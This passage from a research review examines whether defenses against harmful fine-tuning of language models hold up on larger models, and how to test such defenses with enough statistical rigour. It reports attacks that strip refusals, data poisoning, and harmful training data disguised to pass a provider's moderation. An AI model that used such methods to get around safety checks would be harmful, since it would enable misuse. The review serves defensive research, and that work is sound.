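Hossain and colleagues extended TamperBench to two larger models with no added defense. They ran 30 trials of each attack and kept the highest StrongREJECT score, compared with 40 trials for the 8-billion-weight models:

| Model family | Attack | 8 billion weights | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | Harmful fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
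| Qwen3 | Harmful fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3 | A second kind of harmful fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

If each score comes from all 313 StrongREJECT prompts, the rise of 0.10 for Llama is at least 3.9 standard errors, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain it. In the two Qwen3 comparisons, the score rises with size in one and falls in the other. All three results show that large models are vulnerable, but three comparisons are too few to show that vulnerability grows with size.

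Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, looked for such a trend in 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The models belong to eight series, each with several sizes. The researchers fine-tuned every model on data with a harmful ratio of up to 2%, measured how much its StrongREJECT score rose, and fitted the line

rise in score = a + b × log(number of weights)

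Each series has its own value of a, so the slope b compares models only within a series. At the end of fine-tuning, b was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020. If log is the natural logarithm, a model with ten times as many weights gains about 0.15 more, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.24. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the eight series come from only four developers.

Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues estimate a 96% probability that larger Gemma-2 models are less susceptible, after correcting for having singled out this series because it looked unusual. They suggest that the smallest Gemma-2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust. The overall trend is stronger without Gemma-2, but excluding the only contrary series would strengthen almost any trend.

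Part of the rise in StrongREJECT scores may come from better answers rather than fewer refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the two separately in Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of requests for help with biological weapons. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but barely changed accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. That accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest.

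Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by accuracy to estimate how dangerous a model is. A model that complied every time but guessed the answers would still score 0.25. At 95% compliance, the smallest Llama would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81. A large model can therefore become more dangerous than a small one even if its refusals are no easier to remove.

OpenAI ran the strongest attack on a large model, against its own gpt-oss-120b. Before the company released the weights, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Further training brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% while preserving its general capability. As OpenAI employees, the researchers had no reason to exaggerate how easily the company's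 safeguards can be removed.

OpenAI then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of the company's internal tests and did worse on the rest. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" risk level in either field. That conclusion is about how much harm the model could do without its refusals, so it is not evidence that the refusals were robust.

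### Defenses tested on large models

No published work appears to test an alignment-stage defense on a model with more than 30 billion weights. Hossain and colleagues applied their seven defenses only to 8-billion-weight models. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defense that acts during the user's fine-tuning, includes a 14-billion-weight Qwen model in its tests, and Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a 20-billion-weight model.

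The main exception is a defense for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts. For each word fragment, a router activates only a few of them. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* that harmful fine-tuning changes which experts handle harmful requests, so the experts that normally produce refusals may no longer be active. Their defense, SafeMoE, periodically interrupts the user's fine-tuning to push the routing of 100 harmful prompts back toward the original model's routing.

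They tested SafeMoE on five larger models, using fine-tuning data that consisted entirely of harmful examples:

| Model | Total weights | Weights active at once | Harmful score, no defense | Harmful score, SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31 billion | 3.3 billion | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 42 billion | 6.6 billion | 83% | 2% |
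| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141 billion | 39 billion | 78% | 8% |

Each score comes from 100 prompts, so the 95% Wilson interval for Mixtral's 8% runs from 4% to 15%. The reductions of 63 to 81 points are still far too large for the choice of prompts to explain, and far larger than the 11 points by which single runs of equally good methods might differ. SafeMoE also kept the models useful. Mixtral's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 78.9% to 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful data, but only to 78.4% with SafeMoE.

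SafeMoE's results are good evidence that one defense works on several large models against one kind of attack. But SafeMoE tested its own defense, and most of the defenses that other groups retested did worse against stronger attacks. Three of the five models also have fewer active weights than an ordinary 7B model, so their total size overstates how different they are from the usual test models.

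*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two defenses on GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model of undisclosed size. The first, BackdoorAlign, adds safety examples with a hidden trigger phrase to the user's fine-tuning data. The second, the researchers' own method, repairs a model after fine-tuning by briefly training it on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. OpenAI's service requires at least ten examples, so for GPT-4.1 they used ten instead of one.

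Fine-tuning on a database-query task raised the share of harmful prompts that GPT-4.1 answered from 0% to 12.4%. The share was 3.9% with BackdoorAlign and 0% after the repair. With 330 prompts, both improvements are clear. But the database task contains no harmful examples, so this comparison only tests protection against accidental damage. Mixing harmful examples into the same task makes the test much harsher. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share was 18.5% after fine-tuning on the task alone and 96.7% after fine-tuning on the mixture.

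SafeMoE, BackdoorAlign and the one-example repair all act during or after the user's fine-tuning, so they can't protect openly released weights. For open weights, there is therefore plenty of evidence that large models are vulnerable but hardly any on whether a defense would help.

### Does the ranking hold?

Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on the database task and found the same order as for GPT-4.1. The one-example repair did best, BackdoorAlign came second, and using no defense came last. Three results can be ordered in six ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that rankings on small models carry over to frontier systems.

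Rankings can change even among models of fairly similar size. Kim and colleagues compared SafeMoE with four other defenses on three smaller mixture-of-experts models. SafeInstr adds safe examples to the user's data, SaLoRA starts the user's adapter from weights chosen to preserve safety, and SafeDelta discards the weight changes that harm safety most for the task performance they bring. The fourth is Antidote, which deletes harmful weights after fine-tuning. These are the harmful scores after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples:

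| Defense | OLMoE, 7 billion | Qwen1.5-MoE, 14 billion | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 49% | 70% |
| SafeInstr | 46% | 11% | 25% |
| SaLoRA | 24% | 28% | 66% |
| Antidote | 40% | 18% | 70% |
| SafeDelta | 13% | 22% | 47% |
| SafeMoE | 5% | 0% | 1% |

SafeMoE is the best defense on all three models. Among the other four, SafeInstr is worst on OLMoE and best on the other two models. SafeDelta beats SafeInstr by 33 points (5.5 standard errors) on OLMoE but loses to it by 22 points (3.3 standard errors) on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These gaps are too large for the choice of prompts to explain the reversal, which also appears on a second set of harmful prompts.

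The ranking of defenses also depends on how researchers choose settings. Kim and colleagues tuned the rival defenses but rejected any setting that lowered task performance by more than 1 point. On OLMoE, this limit excluded a setting of Antidote that gave a harmful score of 18% instead of 40% but lowered task performance by 1.2 points.

### Vaccine's size claim

The main evidence that Vaccine works better on larger models, as Huang and colleagues suggest, is the pair of reductions on AGNEWS: 2 points for OPT-2.7B and 11 for Llama-2-7B. With four harmful scores near 50%, each from 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between those reductions is

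√(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.045, or 4.5 points

The 95% interval for the 9-point difference runs from about 0 to 18 points and barely excludes zero. It accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts. If each score also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error doubles to about 9 points, as large as the difference.

The pattern is weaker on SST2. The reduction for a third model, Vicuna-7B, was 6.4 points, which is closer to the 5.6 points for the much smaller OPT than to the 10.0 for Llama. The average reduction for the two larger models is 2.6 points greater than OPT's, a difference of less than one standard error.

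More prompts would not fix the comparison between OPT and Llama, because the two models come from different families, with different training data and designs, and any of those differences could explain why Vaccine helped one more than the other. A line also fits any two points exactly, so two models give no estimate of how far models typically fall from the trend. With three models, a 95% confidence interval for the slope can be calculated, but it extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 3.2 for five models.

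Extrapolating to larger models greatly increases the uncertainty, because Llama-2-7B is only 2.6 times the size of OPT-2.7B. If Vaccine's benefit grew linearly with the logarithm of model size, the 9-point difference between these models would imply a gain of 22 points per tenfold increase in size, with an interval of about 1 to 43 points. That range is too wide to be useful for predicting how much Vaccine would help a model with 70 billion weights.

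### Differences besides size

Production models get much more safety training than the few thousand examples used in a typical test. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), an early version of TamperBench, points out that a provider doesn't repeat the expensive reinforcement learning after a customer fine-tunes the model, so the model's refusals have to survive the fine-tuning.

More safety training seems to help, but a production model isn't necessarily more robust than a test model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compares versions of Llama 3 after fine-tuning on a small set of harmless instructions. The version with 256 safety examples answered 85.7% of harmful prompts, the version with 10,000 answered 59.6%, and Meta's production version answered 75.4%. A determined attacker can also bring a production model's refusal rate close to 0%, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

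An alignment-stage defense would have to fit into this longer training. Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine only with supervised safety training, and they list its weak extension to reinforcement learning as a limitation. If a company continued training after applying Vaccine, the later stages might weaken its protection. Vaccine also roughly doubles the time per training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds on Llama-2-7B. The extra time is trivial for 2,000 examples but could be substantial in a full production run.

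Filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data is another measure that typical tests leave out. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, roughly halving several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but did not have the same reduction. After training both models in similar ways not to refuse, they found no sign that gpt-oss was unusually weak in biology. The halving therefore had little visible effect, though a more thorough filter might do better.

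A model's architecture also matters. Kim and colleagues argue that Antidote, SaLoRA and SafeDelta work poorly on mixture-of-experts models because they assume that all weights are always active. That would explain why Antidote made no difference to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the comparison includes no dense model of similar size and training, so other causes are possible.

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. Booster and similar defenses simulate an attacker who uses supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and nobody seems to have tested whether an alignment-stage defense can withstand such an attack. SafeMoE worked on two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only against supervised fine-tuning.

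Commercial services also screen uploads and test the fine-tuned models. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on data with a small share of harmful examples, OpenAI's moderation system detected the harmful behavior and disabled the models. The experimental procedure for testing defenses includes no such checks, so a harmful score can overstate what a customer could do.

Screening doesn't make the defenses redundant, though. Bowen and colleagues disguised harmful examples so that they passed OpenAI's checks, and GPT-4o's refusal rate on a matching set of harmful prompts fell from 94% to 4%. Attacks that get past a filter may look quite different from the plain BeaverTails examples used in most tests. To find out what a defense adds to a real service, researchers would have to test it on data that has passed the service's screening.

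### The case for small models

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a small model many times because each run takes little computation. Kim and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning of OLMoE took an average of 809 seconds on one graphics processor, so a hundred repeats would take less than a day. Even with eight high-end processors, Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't use their toolkit to remove the safeguards from the 405-billion-weight Llama. They had to write separate code for a compressed version, and could apply only one of their two methods to it.

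The low cost also allows much broader tests. Zloczower and colleagues made 84 attack runs, including those on undefended models, and graded nearly 1.8 million answers. Few research groups could afford even a small part of that work on a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

Researchers lose this advantage if they run each experiment only once, which Fraser and colleagues describe as the usual practice because of computing costs. Some newer papers repeat their runs. *Antibody* (2026) averages results over three seeds, with Llama-2-7B as its default model. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) also uses three seeds and reports standard deviations, but these cover only the user's fine-tuning and omit variation from safety training. Larger models need repeated runs too, since accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds in the 35-billion-parameter model that learned to reason in Greek.

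A failure on a small model can also refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. Qi and colleagues needed only small models to contradict the claims for RepNoise and TAR. A success on a small model shows only that the method can work under those conditions. A failure doesn't prove that the method would fail on a large model, but it leaves the developer without evidence for the broader claim.

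A sensible use of small models is therefore to rule out weak defenses with little compute before testing the rest on larger models. This risks discarding a method that works only at a larger scale. No clear example of such a defense has appeared, but with so few tests on large models, one could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Evidence that would support transfer

The most useful experiment would apply one defense to several sizes of the same model family, with the same safety data and repeated runs. Qwen-2.5, for example, comes in versions with 0.5, 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion weights. Three defended and three undefended runs at each size would make 30 runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the standard error of the trend in the defense's benefit would be about 1.8 points per tenfold increase in size, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 5 points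 per tenfold increase. This calculation ignores variation from the choice of prompts and assumes that the benefit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size.

Researchers should tune the attacker's settings separately at each model size. Otherwise, an attack that suits a 7B model may be poorly tuned for a 72B model, making the defense seem to improve with scale. Repeating the experiment on a second model family would guard against generalizing from an exception like Gemma-2.

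To show that a ranking carries over, researchers would need to run at least three or four defenses at every model size. Before testing the largest model, they could publish the ranking they expect based on the smaller ones. A correct prediction for several model families would be much stronger evidence than a ranking noticed afterwards.

Even then, applying the trend to a frontier system would mean extrapolating to a model whose size, design and training are mostly secret. Outsiders can test some defenses directly through a fine-tuning service, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. Only the model's developer can test an alignment-stage defense on it, because nobody else can repeat its safety training.

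## Designing a test that can settle a claim

Suppose a research group wants to know whether its new alignment-stage defense lowers the harmful score by at least 10 points compared with the SFT baseline, without reducing utility by more than 2 points. Getting a convincing answer takes two to three days on one GPU, plus the time to test the models. How convincing the answer is depends largely on decisions the group makes before training.

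### Writing down the claim

"Better by 10 points" could refer to any model, any attack, and an average or a worst case. The group could make it precise like this:

- Model and attack: Llama-3-8B, safety-trained from the base version, then fine-tuned by a customer on math problems with 10% harmful examples.
- Safety: the defense lowers the harmful score, averaged over training runs, by more than 10 points.
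- Utility: before the customer's fine-tuning, the defense lowers MMLU-Pro accuracy by less than 2 points.

Each condition is met only if the whole 95% interval is on the passing side of the margin. A defense with a true benefit of exactly 10 points would pass the safety condition only about one time in 40, so the group needs some reason to expect a larger benefit.

The plan should also fix the number of runs and how to handle a run that goes wrong. If the group adds runs until the result looks good, or drops a run because its score is bad, the reported interval is no longer valid. Chang and colleagues wrote down each prediction and the rule for interpreting the result before running the experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the same for part of their work on Greek. One of their methods improved a measure by 9.1 points, and they reported the gain as real but below the target they had set.

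MMLU-Pro is a reasonable single measure of utility. When an attack lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by a tenth or more, Hossain and colleagues found equally large drops on tests of instruction following, conversation, math and coding in 79% to 89% of cases. But their subset of 560 questions is too small for a 2-point margin. If two models each had 40% accuracy, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 2.9 points, so a test with that margin should use all roughly 12,000 questions.

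With a fixed budget, the group could run the test once on each of five models or five times on one model, a choice Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh. Single runs on five models can show that a defense helps on average, but not whether it helps on any particular model. This claim is about one model, so the budget should go to repeated runs of that model.

### More runs or more prompts

If each of k runs answers its own n prompts, the standard error of the average harmful score is

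√( σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn) )

where p is the harmful score as a fraction and σ is the standard deviation between runs. More prompts shrink only the second term. With σ at 4 points and a harmful score of 30%, the formula gives:

| Runs | Prompts per run | Answers to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
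| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.3 points |

Testing five runs on 200 prompts each is much more informative than testing one run on 1,000 prompts, although the number of answers is the same. Testing the single run on 100,000 prompts would barely improve the result.

The advice is different for people who test finished models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of model calls among questions, rewordings of the instructions and repeated answers. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first. The experiment did not retrain the models, so training could not add any variation.

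In practice, every run usually answers the same prompts. An unusually difficult set then affects all the runs, and averaging over runs doesn't remove that error. If r is the correlation between two runs' results on the same prompt, the standard error becomes

√( σ²/k + [p(1 − p)/n] × [r + (1 − r)/k] )

With r at 0.5, five runs on the same 200 prompts have a standard error of 3.1 points instead of 2.3.

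Using the same prompts for the defense and the baseline can make the comparison more precise. If both answer the same 200 prompts in all five runs, and difficult prompts affect both equally, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.9 points. The standard error would be 3.3 points with new prompts for every run, and 4.4 if each method had its own fixed set. The best choice is therefore one large set of prompts for both methods and all runs. With 1,000 shared prompts, the standard error falls to 2.6 points, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from variation in training.

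The prompts should also be varied. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured how much a model's score on 100 math problems varies with the number of source questions the problems came from. The standard deviation was 2.6 points with 100 sources, 3.9 with 50 and 9.1 with ten. Scores would probably also vary more on harmful prompts that reword the same few requests.

### How many runs

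The extra training is practical at this scale. At the speeds Huang and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B, safety training takes 1.86 hours with Booster and 0.54 hours without it. Each fine-tuning adds 0.10 hours, so one complete run of both methods takes 2.6 hours. The next table uses these times as a rough guide and again assumes a standard deviation of 4 points. It leaves out the choice of prompts, which adds little variation here.

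| Runs per method | Training time | Observed reduction needed to pass | True reduction that passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 hours | 19 points | 22 points |
| 5 | 13 hours | 16 points | 18 points |
| 10 | 26 hours | 14 points | 15 points |
| 20 | 52 hours | 13 points | 14 points |

The defense also has to pass the utility condition. Suppose it truly lowers the harmful score by 20 points and does not reduce utility, and that utility varies by 1 point between runs. It would pass both conditions about two thirds of the time with five runs per method and about 95% with ten, so the group should choose ten.

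If utility varied by 2 points between runs, even ten runs would be too few. A small pilot can give an early warning of this problem, although its estimate of the variation will be rough. The pilot should include both methods, because they may not vary equally. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of unsafe image generation, trained five models on each of two datasets and tested every model with five sampling seeds. The training seed accounted for 6% of the variance with one dataset and 55% with the other.

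That study also contains a mistake to avoid. Its 95% interval for the unsafe rate on the less stable dataset is 16.7% to 18.8%, which is what one gets by treating the 25 measurements as independent, but they come from only five models. An interval based on the five model averages would be wider, about 15% to 20%.

### Which steps to repeat

A complete run includes the defense's own safety training. Repeating only the customer's fine-tuning is almost 20 times faster, but the results then apply to one safety-trained model, as they do in a test of a single released model. To see what this shortcut costs, suppose that safety training and fine-tuning contribute equally to the standard deviation of 4 points:

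| Safety trainings | Fine-tunings of each model | Training time | Standard error the results suggest | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.4 hours | 1.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 50 | 6.9 hours | 0.4 points | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 1 | 9.8 hours | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 4 | 9.0 hours | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

With one safety training, more fine-tunings make the result look very precise but hardly change the true error. With several safety trainings, a few fine-tunings of each model are a good use of time. The most efficient number is the square root of the ratio of their running times multiplied by the ratio of their variances. In this example that is √(1.86/0.10), or about four. The group should average the results for each safety-trained model and count each average as one run.

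Repeating only the test captures even less of the variation. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) proposes a defense that rescales some of a model's weights, and reports averages over five sampling seeds with 100 attack prompts each. The standard deviation for the defended models was at most 3.6 points. This is evidence that the scores of those finished models are fairly stable, but it can't show how much a newly built model's score would differ.

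Every random choice should change between runs: the adapter's starting weights, the sample and order of the safety data, and the sample and order of the customer's data. The choice of settings is also partly random. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that three common ways of choosing settings added, on average, about as much variation as the starting weights did. Repeating the search ten times would take a lot of compute, so this plan includes only one search, and the conclusion applies only to the settings found in it.

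### Tuning both methods

The baseline needs as much tuning as the defense, because weak safety training makes any addition look good. The group could try ten settings for each method and pick the best setting for each by the same rule, such as the lowest harmful score among settings that keep utility within 2 points of the best. This would take another 26 hours.

Published comparisons often tune methods less evenly. Huang and colleagues searched five values of Vaccine's main setting and four of Lisa's, and mention no search for RepNoise. For Booster, they report results for eight values of one setting and six of another.

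Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *ShallowDefend* how much this can matter. Their defense is for multi-turn attacks, in which a user spreads a harmful request over a conversation, not for harmful fine-tuning. When they moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B and kept the settings that had worked on Llama, four rival methods did no better than the undefended model. The researchers found and fixed each cause. The best rival then gave safe answers 85.7% of the time on average, compared with 93.4% for their method. Without the fixes, the best remaining rival would have scored 59.9%, and their method would have led by over 33 points instead of about 8.

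The group should choose settings on one set of 1,000 prompts and keep a different 1,000 for the final test. It also needs to train new models with the chosen settings and new seeds. If all ten settings were equally good, the lowest of ten single-run scores would be about 6.5 points too low on average. Retesting the same model on new prompts would correct less than 1 point of that, because most of the random variation comes from training.

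The classifier used to score a defense should be chosen with the same care. One variant of the defense by Ma and colleagues learned from the verdicts of a classifier called HarmBench-13B, which later served as one of six judges in the evaluation. For that variant, a good score from the other five judges is better evidence than a good score from HarmBench-13B.

### Reporting the result

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the group could report its results. Each method has ten complete runs, and standard deviations across runs are in parentheses. The worst run is the one with the highest harmful score or the lowest accuracy.

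| Measure | SFT baseline | Worst run | Defense | Worst run | Difference (95% interval) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, 10% harmful data | 31.2% (3.9) | 38.0% | 11.1% (4.2) | 21.6% | −20.1 (−24.4 to −15.8) | Below −10: passes |
| Harmful score, clean data | 2.0% (0.6) | 3.1% | 1.6% (0.5) | 2.4% | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.4) | None |
| Fine-tune accuracy | 56.2% (1.4) | 54.0% | 55.8% (1.6) | 53.3% | −0.4 (−2.6 to 1.8) | None |
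| Utility before fine-tuning | 39.6% (0.9) | 38.2% | 39.1% (1.1) | 37.3% | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.6) | Above −2: passes |

The defense meets both conditions. The row for clean data takes two more hours of fine-tuning to produce. It shows that the two methods were about equally safe without an attack, so the 20-point benefit comes from resistance to the harmful examples.

The intervals combine the error from variation between runs with the error from the choice of prompts. For the main result, the standard deviations between runs give a standard error of 1.8 points. To estimate the error from the choice of prompts, the group calculates how often each method led to an unsafe answer to each prompt over its ten runs, then subtracts one method's rate from the other's. If these 1,000 differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, their average has a standard error of 0.95 points. The combined standard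 error is √(1.8² + 0.95²), or 2.0 points, and the t-multiplier for ten runs per method is 2.10.

Another way to compute an interval is to repeatedly draw random samples of both runs and prompts. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) finds that these intervals are wider than ones that vary only the prompts. But it had only three training seeds, and no calculation can recover variation that those three runs didn't include.

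The group should also publish the individual scores. In this example, the ten defended runs scored 7.3%, 8.0%, 8.2%, 9.1%, 9.7%, 10.4%, 11.0%, 12.5%, 13.2% and 21.6%. Nine are close together, and the tenth is nearly twice the average. The claim still holds because it was about the average, and even the worst defended run is below the best baseline run (25.6%). But a provider could end up with a model like the tenth, and ten runs are far too few to support a claim about a determined attacker.

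Publishing every run is possible on a small budget too. Akram and colleagues happened to train their default configuration twice, and they report both results in an appendix. After the attack, the model refused two of the ten prompts in one run and four in the other. They write that their first change would be to use more prompts and several seeds.

Intervals take even less work, because researchers can calculate them from answers they already have. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues give the number of test conversations behind each safety score and a 95% interval for every result in their main table. For the average safety score, they calculate the interval by resampling whole groups of conversations about the same harmful behavior, because conversations within a group are not independent. They also identify the comparisons that remain unsettled. On a set of attacks written by people, for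 example, their method scored 75.2% and the closest rival 70.9%, but they say the data do not establish a difference between the two.

They treat two results as different only if their intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than necessary. On Qwen3-8B, the other variant of their defense averaged 87.6%, against 85.7% for the best rival. They call these results comparable, although the difference is about 2.3 standard errors. Their caution is still sensible, because the intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test conversations, and a second training run could easily change a 1.9-point lead.

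### A checklist for papers without such a test

- Count the test prompts and the complete training runs. If the paper doesn't give the number of runs, assume one.
- Work out the gap from the raw scores. With one run per method, a gap of less than about 11 points could be due to training luck, unless there is evidence that the method varies little.
- Check what any error bars cover. They may come from repeated answers or repeated fine-tuning of a single defended model.
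- Look at the baseline after fine-tuning on clean data. If its harmful score is already high, the defense may only be making up for weak safety training.
- Compare how many settings the researchers tried for their own method and for its rivals, and see whether they chose them on the test prompts.
- Look for a utility score from before the attack, on a test where the undefended model is well above guessing and well below 100%.
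- If the claim is about attackers, look for the worst run instead of the average.
- Search for a test by another group. If there is none, apply the result only to the model and attack in the paper.
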